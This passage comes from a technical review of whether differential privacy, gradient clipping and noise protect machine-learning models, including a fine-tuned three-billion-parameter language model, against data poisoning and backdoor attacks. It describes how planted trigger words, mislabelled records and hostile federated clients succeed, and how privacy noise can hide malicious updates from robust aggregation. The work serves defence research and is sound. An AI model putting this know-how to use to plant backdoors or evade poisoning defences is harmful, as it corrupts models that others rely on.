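Clipping cut the damage from label flipping by more than half, although that damage was already small for an attack that added 4,320 records to 10,800 clean ones. It did nothing against the strong indiscriminate attack, whose 4,320 records were 3,970 copies of one coat picture and 350 dress pictures of just two kinds. Clipping shortens the gradient of each copy, but the gradients of thousands of copies still add up in the same direction. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would probably expose it.

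The targeted attacks used records that looked normal and had correct labels, and the victim retrained an existing model on them. Clipping worked well when the attacker used only one such record. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut the attack's success rate to 1.3% at C = 1, and a run with C = 2 and σ = 0.8 stopped the attack completely. But on CIFAR-10, clipping at C = 0.1 reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.

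An attacker who could add more records nearly always succeeded against clipping alone, because the clipped gradients add up. Lowering the clipping norm from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of records needed from about 1.1 to 5.4 and reduced accuracy by about 1%. Adding noise cut the success rate to 7.1% and raised the number of records needed to 27.5, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy, which made it useless.

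Most of the useful results came from settings with no meaningful privacy. Clipping without noise gives no finite ε, and a noise multiplier of 0.01 gives an extremely large one. These results are the best evidence in the study that a model can resist some poisoning without being private.

One result does not fit either explanation well. The team trained a model on clean Purchase-100 data with DP-SGD's clipping and a little noise, then retrained it on poisoned data without clipping or noise. The single-record attack succeeded against 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when the starting model had been trained normally. Retraining did not limit the planted record's gradient, so the earlier training must have made the model harder for poisoned data to change. Attackers who could plant several records still always succeeded, but they needed an average of 3.5 records instead of 1.8.

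*Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on targeted poisoning, cites the same study as evidence for the opposite view, that gradient noise is the key factor, and so tests a defence with fixed clipping and increasing noise. The study's results allow both interpretations, since clipping provided most of the protection against one planted record, but only noise stopped several.

### Why clipping can work without privacy

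Logistic regression, a simple model that outputs the probability of each of two classes, shows the mechanism. If every record's measurements have length 1, the gradient on a record has length 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the record's label. Take a clipping norm of 0.2:

| Record | Probability of its label | Gradient length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical malicious file | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
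| Copy of a malicious file, labelled harmless | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Honest record of an unusual file | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Clipping removes about four fifths of the mislabelled copy's influence and none of the typical file's. It also removes more than two thirds of the influence of the correctly labelled but unusual file, because it shrinks the large gradients of files the model predicts poorly, whether or not they are malicious.

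Statisticians have long used the same idea to keep outliers from dominating an estimate. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of linear models, clipping amounts to training on a different convex loss (one with no false minima). *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) explains that in linear regression this new loss corresponds to the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to a threshold B and grows linearly beyond it. With B = 1, the penalty for an error of 10 is 9.5 instead of 50.

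There are also guarantees for clipping that involve no ε. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, let an attacker inspect the gradient at each of T steps and replace up to q of them with anything. For smooth convex losses, and honest gradients with finite variance, the final model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

LR²(ℓ + q)/T + sR√((ℓ + q)/T)

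Here L measures how sharply the loss curves, R bounds the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, s is the spread of the honest gradients, and ℓ grows slowly with the confidence required. When the second term dominates and q is much larger than ℓ, an attacker must replace four times as many gradients to double the bound. Without clipping, a single replaced gradient could move the model any distance. The theorem limits only the overall loss, so an attacker could still change the verdict on one file. It also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

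Sosnin and colleagues also rely on clipping to certify a single model against arbitrary replacement records. They clip every coordinate of each gradient to between −κ and κ, so n planted records can shift any coordinate of the summed gradient by at most nκ. Useful certificates from this method tend to require large batches or few passes over the data.

Clipping to a fixed norm C violates a standard definition of robustness, under which the error must vanish when honest updates agree. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with a short example. If every honest participant sends the same update of length 2C, clipping halves it. In this example the update still points the right way, so the practical effect would be slower training.

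Evidence that clipping protects neural networks from wrong labels is mixed. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tested clipping in a method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. With 30% of the training labels wrong, the clipped model reached 73.7% accuracy, higher than the unclipped model, and mislabelled examples were clipped significantly more often than the rest. The advantage lasted until half of the labels were wrong. However, *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) and *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) both cite a 2020 result by Menon and colleagues that clipping parameter gradients does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels. A clipped outlier still contributes a gradient with norm equal to the clipping threshold C, however implausible its label is, whereas a more robust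 loss would reduce its contribution towards zero.

### Private models that did worse than undefended ones

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) tests whether privacy helps when there is no gradient clipping. It uses objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss function once and then finds the parameters that minimise the result. As ε grows, this procedure turns into ordinary training, so any difference between the two is due to privacy. The experiment used logistic regression to distinguish the digits 3 and 5 in MNIST. The attack replaced five training records with five copies of a chosen test image under the wrong label.

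They judged a defence by two measures. The first, vulnerability, compares the target's loss under three kinds of training:

V = (loss with defence, poisoned − loss without defence, clean) / (loss without defence, poisoned − loss without defence, clean)

A perfect defence scores 0, and a defence no better than ordinary training scores 1. The score is negative if the target's loss ends up lower than it would be after ordinary training on clean data. The other metric, friendly fire, measures the harm a defence does to records that nobody attacked. It is the probability that the defence raises a record's loss by more than a threshold T.

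The researchers then tested clipped gradient descent with the noise switched off. The table gives the medians over the targets, along with the middle half of the vulnerability scores:

| Training | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Middle half | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 10.41 to 88.02 | 0.37 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 9.14 to 57.76 | 0.28 |
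| Private, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 7.07 to 41.87 | 0.19 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | 1.09 to 21.06 | 0 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0.01 to 5.00 | 0 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | −0.50 to 2.08 | 0 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | −0.57 to 3.50 | 0.03 |

Stronger privacy made both measures worse. The same pattern appeared on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, where median vulnerability fell as privacy weakened, from 4.32 at ε = 0.5 to 1.16 at ε = 2, but never dropped below 1. Clipping caused much less friendly fire than the private models did, even though its threshold was stricter (T = 0.01, compared with 0.1).

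All four clipping norms would give the same ε at a given noise multiplier, but without noise their median vulnerability ranged from 0.24 to 5.67.

Oprea and Jagielski then checked whether privacy and poisoning harm the same records. For each target, they measured how much a single planted record raised the target's loss in ordinary training, and how often private models classified the target correctly. The correlation between the two measures was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST (using the logarithm of the poisoning damage). The records that were easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often got wrong.

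A likely explanation is that these records lie near the boundary between the classes, where a small change to the model can flip the prediction. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly argues that inputs whose predicted label fluctuates during training are easier to poison.

Clipping can also harm such records. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that clipping and noise together kept a model with ε below 10 from learning a digit that had only 50 training images. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) traces most of the uneven damage between groups to clipping, which can turn the average gradient away from the direction that would reduce error on some groups. A malware detector could likewise fail to learn a new family with few samples.

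### Why the choice of comparison matters

The theorem of Ma and colleagues compares two private models, one trained on poisoned data and the other on clean data. This comparison measures the attacker's influence but not how privacy itself affects the target.

Suppose an ordinary detector misses a malicious program in 1% of training runs, and five planted records raise this to 40%. A very noisy private detector misses the program in 50% of runs on clean data and 51% on poisoned data. Poisoning adds only one percentage point, so the private detector is highly resistant by Ma and colleagues' comparison. But the ordinary detector misses the program less often, even when poisoned. With the miss rate in place of the loss, V is (51 − 1)/(40 − 1), or about 1.3.

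In this example, 49 of the 50 extra percentage points come from noise and one comes from the attacker. A vulnerability above 1 therefore does not show that the attacker has gained influence. Oprea and Jagielski reply that if a record is misclassified, it makes no difference whether poisoning or privacy was the cause. That is a good reason for a company to compare a private detector with an ordinary one before adopting the private one as a defence. But it does not contradict the theorem, which Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge becomes useful once a developer has to train privately anyway.

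### How much the logistic regression result proves

The vulnerability scores are ratios of losses, so they make the change in predictions look larger than it is. Suppose ordinary training gives the target a loss of 0.001 on clean data and 0.011 on poisoned data, and private training gives it 0.274. V is then 27.3, the median score at ε = 0.5. But at a loss of 0.274 the model still gives the correct class a probability of 76%, so the attack has failed. Some of the private models' targets were surely misclassified, but we cannot tell how many from the scores.

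The scores for privacy and clipping also have different baselines. The undefended model was 100% accurate in the objective perturbation experiment and 95.7% accurate in the clipping experiment. A model that fits its data almost perfectly has very small losses, and dividing by a small loss makes V large. Part of the gap between 27.28 and 0.24 may therefore come from the difference between the undefended models.

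Clipping itself was not a reliable defence. It beat ordinary training in 45% of cases at a clipping norm of C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. At C = 0.05 the median target was considerably worse off than with no defence, so clipping with a badly chosen norm can also do harm. These figures come from 20 targets with 25 training runs each, using a simple attack that was not designed to counter the defence.

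The result also doesn't carry over directly to DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds noise once to the loss of a convex model, while DP-SGD adds fresh noise to the gradients at every step and usually trains a neural network. The researchers also scaled every image to length 1 for both the private and the ordinary model, which limits each record's gradient in logistic regression. The experiment therefore shows the effect of noise when each record's influence is already limited. Newer forms of objective perturbation, such as the one in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024), build clipping into the loss.

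Oprea and Jagielski point to evidence that neural networks may behave differently. In an earlier federated learning experiment, adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone. They thought this might come from an undocumented effect of noise on the optimisation. Another team, using much larger models than Oprea and Jagielski did, found private training useful for detecting anomalies and backdoors.

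### Separating clipping from noise

Finding out which component protects a model takes at least three kinds of training:

1. Ordinary training, with no clipping or noise.
2. Training with clipping at norm C and no noise.
3. Training with the same clipping and with noise of standard deviation σC.

Ordinary training, training with clipping alone, and training with clipping and noise must each run many times on clean data and on poisoned data. The change in attack success from ordinary to clipped training is the effect of clipping, and any further change after adding noise is the effect of noise. The clean runs show how often the model misclassifies the target without an attack.

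The learning rate, batch size, optimiser and number of steps have to stay the same throughout. The learning rate matters most because clipping, like a lower learning rate, shortens each step. If nearly all gradients are longer than the clipping threshold C, reducing C to a tenth has almost the same effect as reducing the learning rate to a tenth, and the model learns both its task and the planted behaviour more slowly.

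Even with matched settings, a model trained with noise may resist an attack only because it has learned less. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compared clipping alone with DP-SGD on the language model RoBERTa-base, under four clipping settings. The noisy runs had a higher validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, although the gap narrowed later. A poisoning experiment should therefore include a model trained with clipping alone and stopped early, when its clean accuracy matches that of the noisy model. If both models resist the attack equally well, the noise adds no protection beyond what shorter training provides.

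Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the three-way comparison for data leakage. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four language models and used the same clipping norm, learning rate, batch size and number of passes for each model. Clipping delayed the recovery of this data unevenly. Adding noise at ε = 5 prevented recovery in every test, even for items repeated 50 times. Noise clearly adds protection against leakage that clipping does not provide.

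The evidence on noise is less clear for poisoning. Hong and colleagues held the clipping norm at 4 and varied the noise. Noise increased the damage from label flipping. It sharply reduced the success of attacks with several planted records, but those models lost so much accuracy that they may have resisted only because they had learned less. Oprea and Jagielski never added noise to clipped training, since they used a different algorithm for their private models. Noise helped in two other studies that held clipping fixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) found that more noise at a clipping norm of 1.2 lowered both the success of a backdoor and the model's accuracy. *SparseFed* (2021) compared federated training with and without noise at a clipping norm of 5. Noise made the model more robust, but strict clipping with enough noise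 to stop most of the attack reduced test accuracy by 20%, at settings that gave no privacy guarantee.

Protection does not always require weak privacy. *Amulet* (2025) reports that when an attacker had planted few records, DP-SGD at ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model and reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points. So the strong claim that noise never helps does not hold for neural networks. The weaker claim, that clipping provides much of the protection, has better support. For example, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that many poisoning attacks perform much worse under clipping alone. It is still unclear how much of the remaining benefit is specific to noise and how much comes from the model having learned less.

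## The case that noise hides malicious updates in shared training

In federated learning, a hostile client can send any update and skip the clipping and noise that the training program specifies. The server can judge each update only by its values, and when honest clients add noise, their updates look erratic too. Some researchers therefore argue that noise in shared training can help the attacker, although early experiments suggested the opposite.

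### Early evidence in favour of noise

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested participant-level differential privacy against a backdoor attack. The defence weakened the backdoor only at settings that also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. Clipping mattered more than noise because the attack used large updates to move the model a long way.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, reported a better trade-off. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and drew 30 clients per round. One hostile client took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The server clipped every update to a maximum length, which the attacker knew and stayed within. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of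 5 did not stop it, but adding a little Gaussian noise helped. The team chose the noise for its effect on the attack and did not try to provide privacy.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, then tested noise strong enough for a meaningful ε. In the client-side version, each client ran DP-SGD on its own data, which protected single records. In the central version, the server added noise to the combined updates, which protected whole participants, so the two kinds of ε are not comparable. The test on the same type of digits had 2,400 clients and ran for 300 rounds. Each round included 24 clients, one of them an attacker. The backdoor made the model read any image with one altered pixel as a 0.

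| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 5, weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Client-side DP, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Client-side DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

(The paper also gives 69% for the accuracy of client-side DP at ε = 3.)

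Naseri and colleagues concluded that DP defends better than clipping or weak noise. Their figures support this for clipping at 5, but clipping at 3 came within one percentage point of the best private model's defence and was about 12 points more accurate. Central DP at ε = 8 did no better than clipping at 5. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 photographs, where clipping alone cut the attack's success from 90% to 26% without reducing accuracy. Central DP cut it to 48% at ε = 6 and to 8% at ε = 2.8, but at ε = 2.8 accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

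On a task that sorted tweets by mood, central DP cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%. That is little better than guessing between two answers, so the model may have resisted the backdoor only because it had learned so little. The strongest evidence for noise came from predicting the next word in Reddit comments, with 51,548 participants. Central DP at ε = 1.2 roughly halved the success rates of two backdoors and cut a third backdoor's rate from 81% to 50%, while accuracy fell only from 19% to 16%. Clipping alone left all three rates at 60% or higher.

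These experiments mostly assumed that attackers followed the rules. Naseri and colleagues also tested hostile clients that skipped the client-side noise while honest clients added it, and the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. They attribute this to the limits that private training puts on honest clients' updates, which give a client that ignores those limits more influence on the shared model.

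### How noise spreads honest updates apart

Clipping limits each update, but the clipped updates of several hostile clients can still add up. Many proposed defences therefore replace the plain average with robust aggregation. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Krum picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Both rules rely on honest updates lying close together, so that a malicious one stands out.

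Suppose that every honest client computes the same gradient, of length 1, and a hostile client sends the exact opposite, also of length 1. Without noise, the honest updates coincide and the hostile one is at distance 2 from them. Now let every client add Gaussian noise, including the hostile one. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, set the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter to

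s = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

where C is the clipping norm, b is the number of records in a client's batch, and ε and δ describe the guarantee for a single step. With C = 1, b = 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, s is about 0.42. That is modest for one parameter, but every parameter receives its own noise. In a model with d parameters, the noise on one update has a typical length of s√d, and the noise separating two updates has a typical length of s√(2d).

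| Parameters | Length of the noise on one update | Distance between two honest updates | Distance from an honest to the hostile update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no noise | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 69 | 3.5 | 4.98 | 5.37 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 59.95 | 59.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 424 | 599.491 | 599.494 |

With 69 parameters, the hostile update is about 0.39 further away than an honest one, but chance alone makes the distances between honest updates vary by about 0.42. With a million parameters, the hostile update is 0.003 further away, and a rule based on distance has almost no chance of finding the hostile client.

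A hostile update can still do harm when noise hides it. Random noise partly cancels out as the server combines updates from many clients over many rounds, but hostile updates that push in the same direction each time add up.

Larger batches help because the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size b. In a 69-parameter model, raising the batch size from 50 to 500 records puts two honest updates about 0.5 apart and the hostile one about 2.1 from an honest one, so it stands out again. With a million parameters and the same batch size of 500, those distances are 59.95 and 59.98, too close to distinguish the hostile update reliably.

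### How large the batches have to be

Guerraoui and colleagues turned this problem into a condition on the noise, batch size and number of parameters. They started from an existing test for aggregation rules that withstand "Byzantine" clients, meaning clients that may send anything at all. A rule passes if the spread of the honest updates, divided by the length of the true gradient g, is at most some number k. With privacy noise, the test becomes

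√(V + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ) / (b²ε²)) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

Here V is the variance that honest gradients have even without added noise, because each client draws a random batch. The other term under the root, ds², is the variance of the noise. k depends on the rule, the number of clients n and the number of hostile clients f. The most tolerant rule they considered averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, and has k = (n − f)/(√8 · f).

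With 11 clients, 5 of them hostile, k is about 0.42. In the 69-parameter example, the left-hand side is at least 3.5, even if V is zero and the true gradient is as long as possible. Passing the test would take batches of at least 415 records instead of 50.

For a fixed share of hostile clients, the batch size has to grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of model parameters. Guerraoui and colleagues say that ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000, but that figure leaves out the constants in the formula. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and only one hostile client in 11, the formula requires about 30,000 records per client at every step.

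They also trained a 69-parameter logistic regression model to recognise phishing websites, again with 5 hostile clients out of 11. With batches of 50, the model withstood two published attacks without noise, and learned well with noise when there was no attack. When noise and an attack were combined, the aggregation rule protected the model noticeably less. Batches of 500 removed the problem. Batches of 10 were large enough for ordinary training, but at that size noise did serious damage even without an attack. Privacy and robust aggregation can therefore work together, but in this case they needed 50 times as much data per step as ordinary training.

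### The limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy together

The 2021 condition has a weakness. A rule that passes the test is safe, but one that fails it may be safe too. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, avoided this weakness by proving a limit for every possible algorithm. In their setting the server follows the protocol but may spy on the clients, so each client has to protect its own data. If an algorithm gives each client (ε, δ)-DP and withstands f hostile clients out of n, its error can be as large as a constant times

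d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

ignoring logarithms. Here m is the number of records per client, and G measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The term with d is the cost of privacy alone, and the term with G² is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra cost of having both. The proof concerns the estimation of an average, but *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that many training procedures, including SGD, reduce to this task under standard assumptions.

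The middle term is smaller than the 2021 result might suggest. Its ratio to the error from privacy alone is f/d, so with f = 5 hostile clients and d = 1 million parameters, it adds only a tiny fraction of that error. Allouah and colleagues designed an aggregation rule that achieves this limit, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth and strongly convex losses. The rule compares every group of n − f updates and averages the one whose greatest spread in any direction is smallest.

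The number of groups soon becomes unmanageable, rising from 15,504 with 20 clients and 5 attackers to about 17 trillion with 100 clients and 10 attackers. For rules that need less computation, such as the coordinate-wise median, the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues could obtain has a middle term d times larger. With 5 attackers, that makes the extra error about five times the error due to privacy. The conflict in large models therefore comes mainly from the rules that servers have enough computing power to run. It persists in newer theory. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still has a term in its error bound that combines privacy noise with robust aggregation.

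The formula also implies that federations of organisations are less exposed than federations of phones, because each organisation holds more records. Ten times as many records per client cuts both privacy terms by a factor of 100 but doesn't change the last term, so banks or hospitals with very different data stay exposed however much data each one holds.

A small simulation in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) also suggests that noise can hide malicious updates, though it used only synthetic data. With 5 of 20 clients hostile, a trimmed mean reached an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.393 without noise and 0.119 with client-side noise. The noisy model's accuracy was 65%, lower than the roughly 70% it would get by always predicting the more common class.

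### Tests of poisoning under client-side noise

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. They tested three training protocols in which clients add their own noise. The attackers aimed to ruin the shared model rather than plant a backdoor. All the datasets had ten classes, so an error rate of 90% is no better than random guessing.

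With plain averaging, two hostile clients out of 20 were enough to sharply raise the error rate. When clients ran DP-SGD, the strongest attack raised it from 5% to 89% on MNIST digits, from 22% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 37% to 90% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 model. Client-side noise does not prevent this if the server accepts updates of any length.

Robust aggregation helped until the attackers adapted to it. With three hostile clients on Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, kept the error rate of the DP-SGD version below 31% against attacks not designed to evade it. Against attacks designed for Multi-Krum, error rates in the two protocols that add noise to gradients passed 60% with three hostile clients and approached 80% with four, even though the server had set Multi-Krum to tolerate eight. A trimmed mean that dropped the five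 highest and five lowest values also failed on MNIST, with error rates of up to 90% from three hostile clients. These attackers could see every honest client's upload, which is a strong assumption.

Wang and colleagues found that the damage grew with more noise when they lowered ε from 33 to 0.75 in the same two protocols. At 0.75, one or two hostile clients could do severe damage even under robust aggregation. Some of that damage may come from the noise itself, since the third protocol stopped converging altogether when ε fell from 0.674 to 0.673. But the result fits the geometric argument. So does their finding that, under Multi-Krum, models were generally easier to ruin when the clients' data differed more, since such differences also spread honest updates apart.

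An attack that ruins the model is easy to notice, but private training makes the damage harder to repair. Each round uses up some of the honest clients' privacy budget, so the server cannot simply restart training with them.

Backdoors are harder to notice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise weakened attackers who complied with the privacy protocol but also made their updates harder to detect.

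### Who applies the clipping and the noise

The favourable and unfavourable results differ mainly in who enforces the limits on the size of updates. A trusted server can clip every update itself, and it receives the updates before noise is added, so the noise does not hide malicious updates from it. Allouah and colleagues cite proofs that privacy and robustness reinforce each other in this setting.

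If the server also uses robust aggregation, noise calculated for a plain sum may be too weak, because changing one client's update can change which other updates the rule keeps. The clipping should also happen on the server, because a hostile client could remove it from its own part of the program. Naseri and colleagues describe their central version as clipping on the server, but their printed algorithm puts the clipping in the client's part.

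A server cannot easily restore the limit on update length once clients add their own noise. In the million-parameter example, an honest update has length 1 before noise and about 424 after it. If the server set the limit at 424, a hostile client could send a false update 424 times as long as an honest gradient, but a limit of 1 would shrink the gradient in every honest update to about 1/424 of its length.

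Cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates solves part of the problem. It lets each client add less noise, and if a fifth of the clients leave out theirs, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by only about 11%. But it also hides individual updates from the server, which then cannot clip them or apply a median. Clients would have to prove that their hidden updates are within the clipping limit, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem. Without such proofs, client-side clipping and noise limit only the clients that choose to apply them.

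## How many poisoned records private training withstands

When a company trains a model centrally, it does the clipping and adds the noise itself, so an attacker can't skip either step but can still choose how many records to plant. The formal guarantees cover a handful of poisoned records at ε = 1 and about one at ε = 8, whereas someone who uploads files to a malware-scanning service could plausibly plant hundreds. Above the guaranteed limits, only experiments can show whether private training helps.

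### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

The most informative experiment is in *Amulet*, which describes a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. For the 2026 version, which added a language model, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller fine-tuned Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2, a standard dataset, and trained only a small set of added parameters and a new output layer.

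The attacker inserted a short nonsense word at a random place in some training sentences and gave all of those sentences the same chosen label. If the backdoor works, the model gives that label to any sentence containing the word. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over five runs. The last column is for ONION, a defence that filters text and does not use differential privacy.

| Planted records | Share of the data | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | ONION |
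|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 8.3% |

Private training with DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records, roughly halved the success of one planted with 673, and had almost no effect on one planted with 3,367. Testing at only one of these counts would have given a misleading picture of how well DP-SGD defends against poisoning.

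The attacker needed between 6 and 67 planted records to succeed half the time against the undefended model and roughly 670 against the private ones, which is between 10 and 100 times as many.

An ordinary model trained on clean data classified 95.8% of test sentences correctly. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 at ε = 1. Reducing ε from 8 to 1 added very little security. At 673 poisoned records, the two settings differ by less than five points, and each figure has a standard error of more than four. A developer who wanted only protection from this backdoor would do better with ε = 8.

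ONION uses a language model to measure how natural a text is, and deletes words whose removal makes the text more natural. It cleaned both the training and test sentences, which lowered accuracy by about two points. The attack success rate stayed near 8% however many records the attacker planted.

Even that 8% probably overstates the attack's remaining effect. ONION removed the nonsense word from every triggered test sentence, so nothing triggered the backdoor. The remaining "successes" must be ordinary mistakes by a classifier that is about 94% accurate. The 2.0% for DP-SGD is therefore not clear evidence that it defends better than ONION, even at 67 records. A model with 90% accuracy that wrongly gives the target label to only 2% of triggered sentences is probably making most of its mistakes on sentences that do belong to the target class.

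ONION looks for words that don't fit, so a trigger made of natural phrases would be harder for it to find. It also has no direct equivalent for Windows programs or network connections. DP-SGD works on gradients, so a developer can apply it to text, programs or network connections without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### More protection than the theorem explains

*Amulet* says its results follow the bound of Ma and colleagues, under which protection weakens as the number of planted records grows. The results match the bound in direction but differ greatly from it in size. At ε = 1, the bound allows 67 records to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, which is too large to restrict anything.

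The bound also gives the minimum number of records an attacker would need. Against the undefended model, 67 planted records cut the share of triggered sentences classified correctly to 1.1%. A private model that starts at about 98% would need an 89-fold reduction to fall that low. The natural logarithm of 89 is about 4.5, so under the bound five records could be enough at ε = 1, and one at ε = 8. In the experiment, 67 records had almost no effect at either setting.

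A formal guarantee against 67 poisoned records would require much stronger privacy. By the Gaussian formula for certified votes, a 99% majority withstands 67 changed records only if μ is below about 0.035. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.1 at δ = 0.00001.

The results also depend on ε much less than the theorem suggests. Leaving δ aside, the bound depends only on ε multiplied by the number of planted records, so it is the same for 67 records at ε = 8 as for 536 records at ε = 1. The attack with 67 records at ε = 8 succeeded 3.6% of the time. If the bound described the real protection, that rate should have been not far below the 50.2% measured for 673 records at ε = 1.

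Most of the protection seems to come from something the two settings share. Clipping is the obvious candidate, in line with the view that it protects models whether or not they are private, and slower learning is another. The amount of noise may also have differed less than the two values of ε suggest, because a small change in noise can change ε a lot when privacy is weak. *Amulet* reports neither the noise multiplier nor the clipping norm, and it has no run with clipping alone, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

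The gap between theorem and experiment is less surprising given what the theorem has to cover. Suppose each batch holds 256 records and the noise multiplier is 1. With 67 planted records in the dataset, one appears in about every fourth batch. Its clipped gradient has length at most C, and the noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of C, so the noise easily hides the gradient in a single step.

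But the planted gradients add up over many steps, while the noise partly cancels. One pass over the data takes about 263 steps. In the worst case, all 67 planted gradients have length C and point in the same direction, for a total of 67C. The noise in that direction adds up to about √263 · C, or 16C. The planted gradients would then outweigh the noise within one pass, and the theorem has to allow for this case.

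The backdoor in the experiment was much less efficient. Its planted records were ordinary sentences with one added word, so their gradients also reflected the rest of each sentence, and nobody had designed them to stay effective after clipping. The *Amulet* paper describes 67 such records as a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, and 3,367 as a subpopulation whose members push the model in the same direction.

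The 2.0% figure comes from a test against one standard attack designed for undefended models. An attacker who knows about the clipping might do considerably better with the same 67 records.

### Attackers who know the defence

An image experiment in *DP-InstaHide*, by Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), shows how much such knowledge helps. Their defence changes the training data instead of the gradients. It averages several randomly chosen images, along with their labels, and adds random noise to the result. The averaging dilutes a planted image with others that are probably clean.

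With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, averaging images four at a time, without noise, held the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* to a 5% success rate when the attacker did not expect the defence. The rate was 55% when the attacker designed the altered images with the averaging in mind. Against a different defence, which trains on whichever modified copy of an image the model handles worst, the same preparation raised the attack's success rate from about 5% to 20%. Adding enough noise to the images in that second defence stopped even the prepared attacker.

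Borgnia and colleagues proved a privacy guarantee for the combination of averaging and noise. If the defender produces T mixed images from a dataset of n, each the average of k originals plus Laplace noise of scale σ, the result satisfies DP with δ = 0 and

ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ)))

Averaging k images makes the guarantee at least k times stronger than the simple bound for noise alone, but it is still very weak at the noise levels Borgnia and colleagues used. For 50,000 mixed images, each made from four originals, and noise of scale 16/255, the formula gives an ε of about 210. Even this assumes that any two images differ by at most 1 in total across all their pixels. The formal guarantee therefore can't explain the strong results on poisoning. Borgnia and colleagues remark that measured protection tends to exceed the theoretical limit, probably because the worst case is rare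 in practice.

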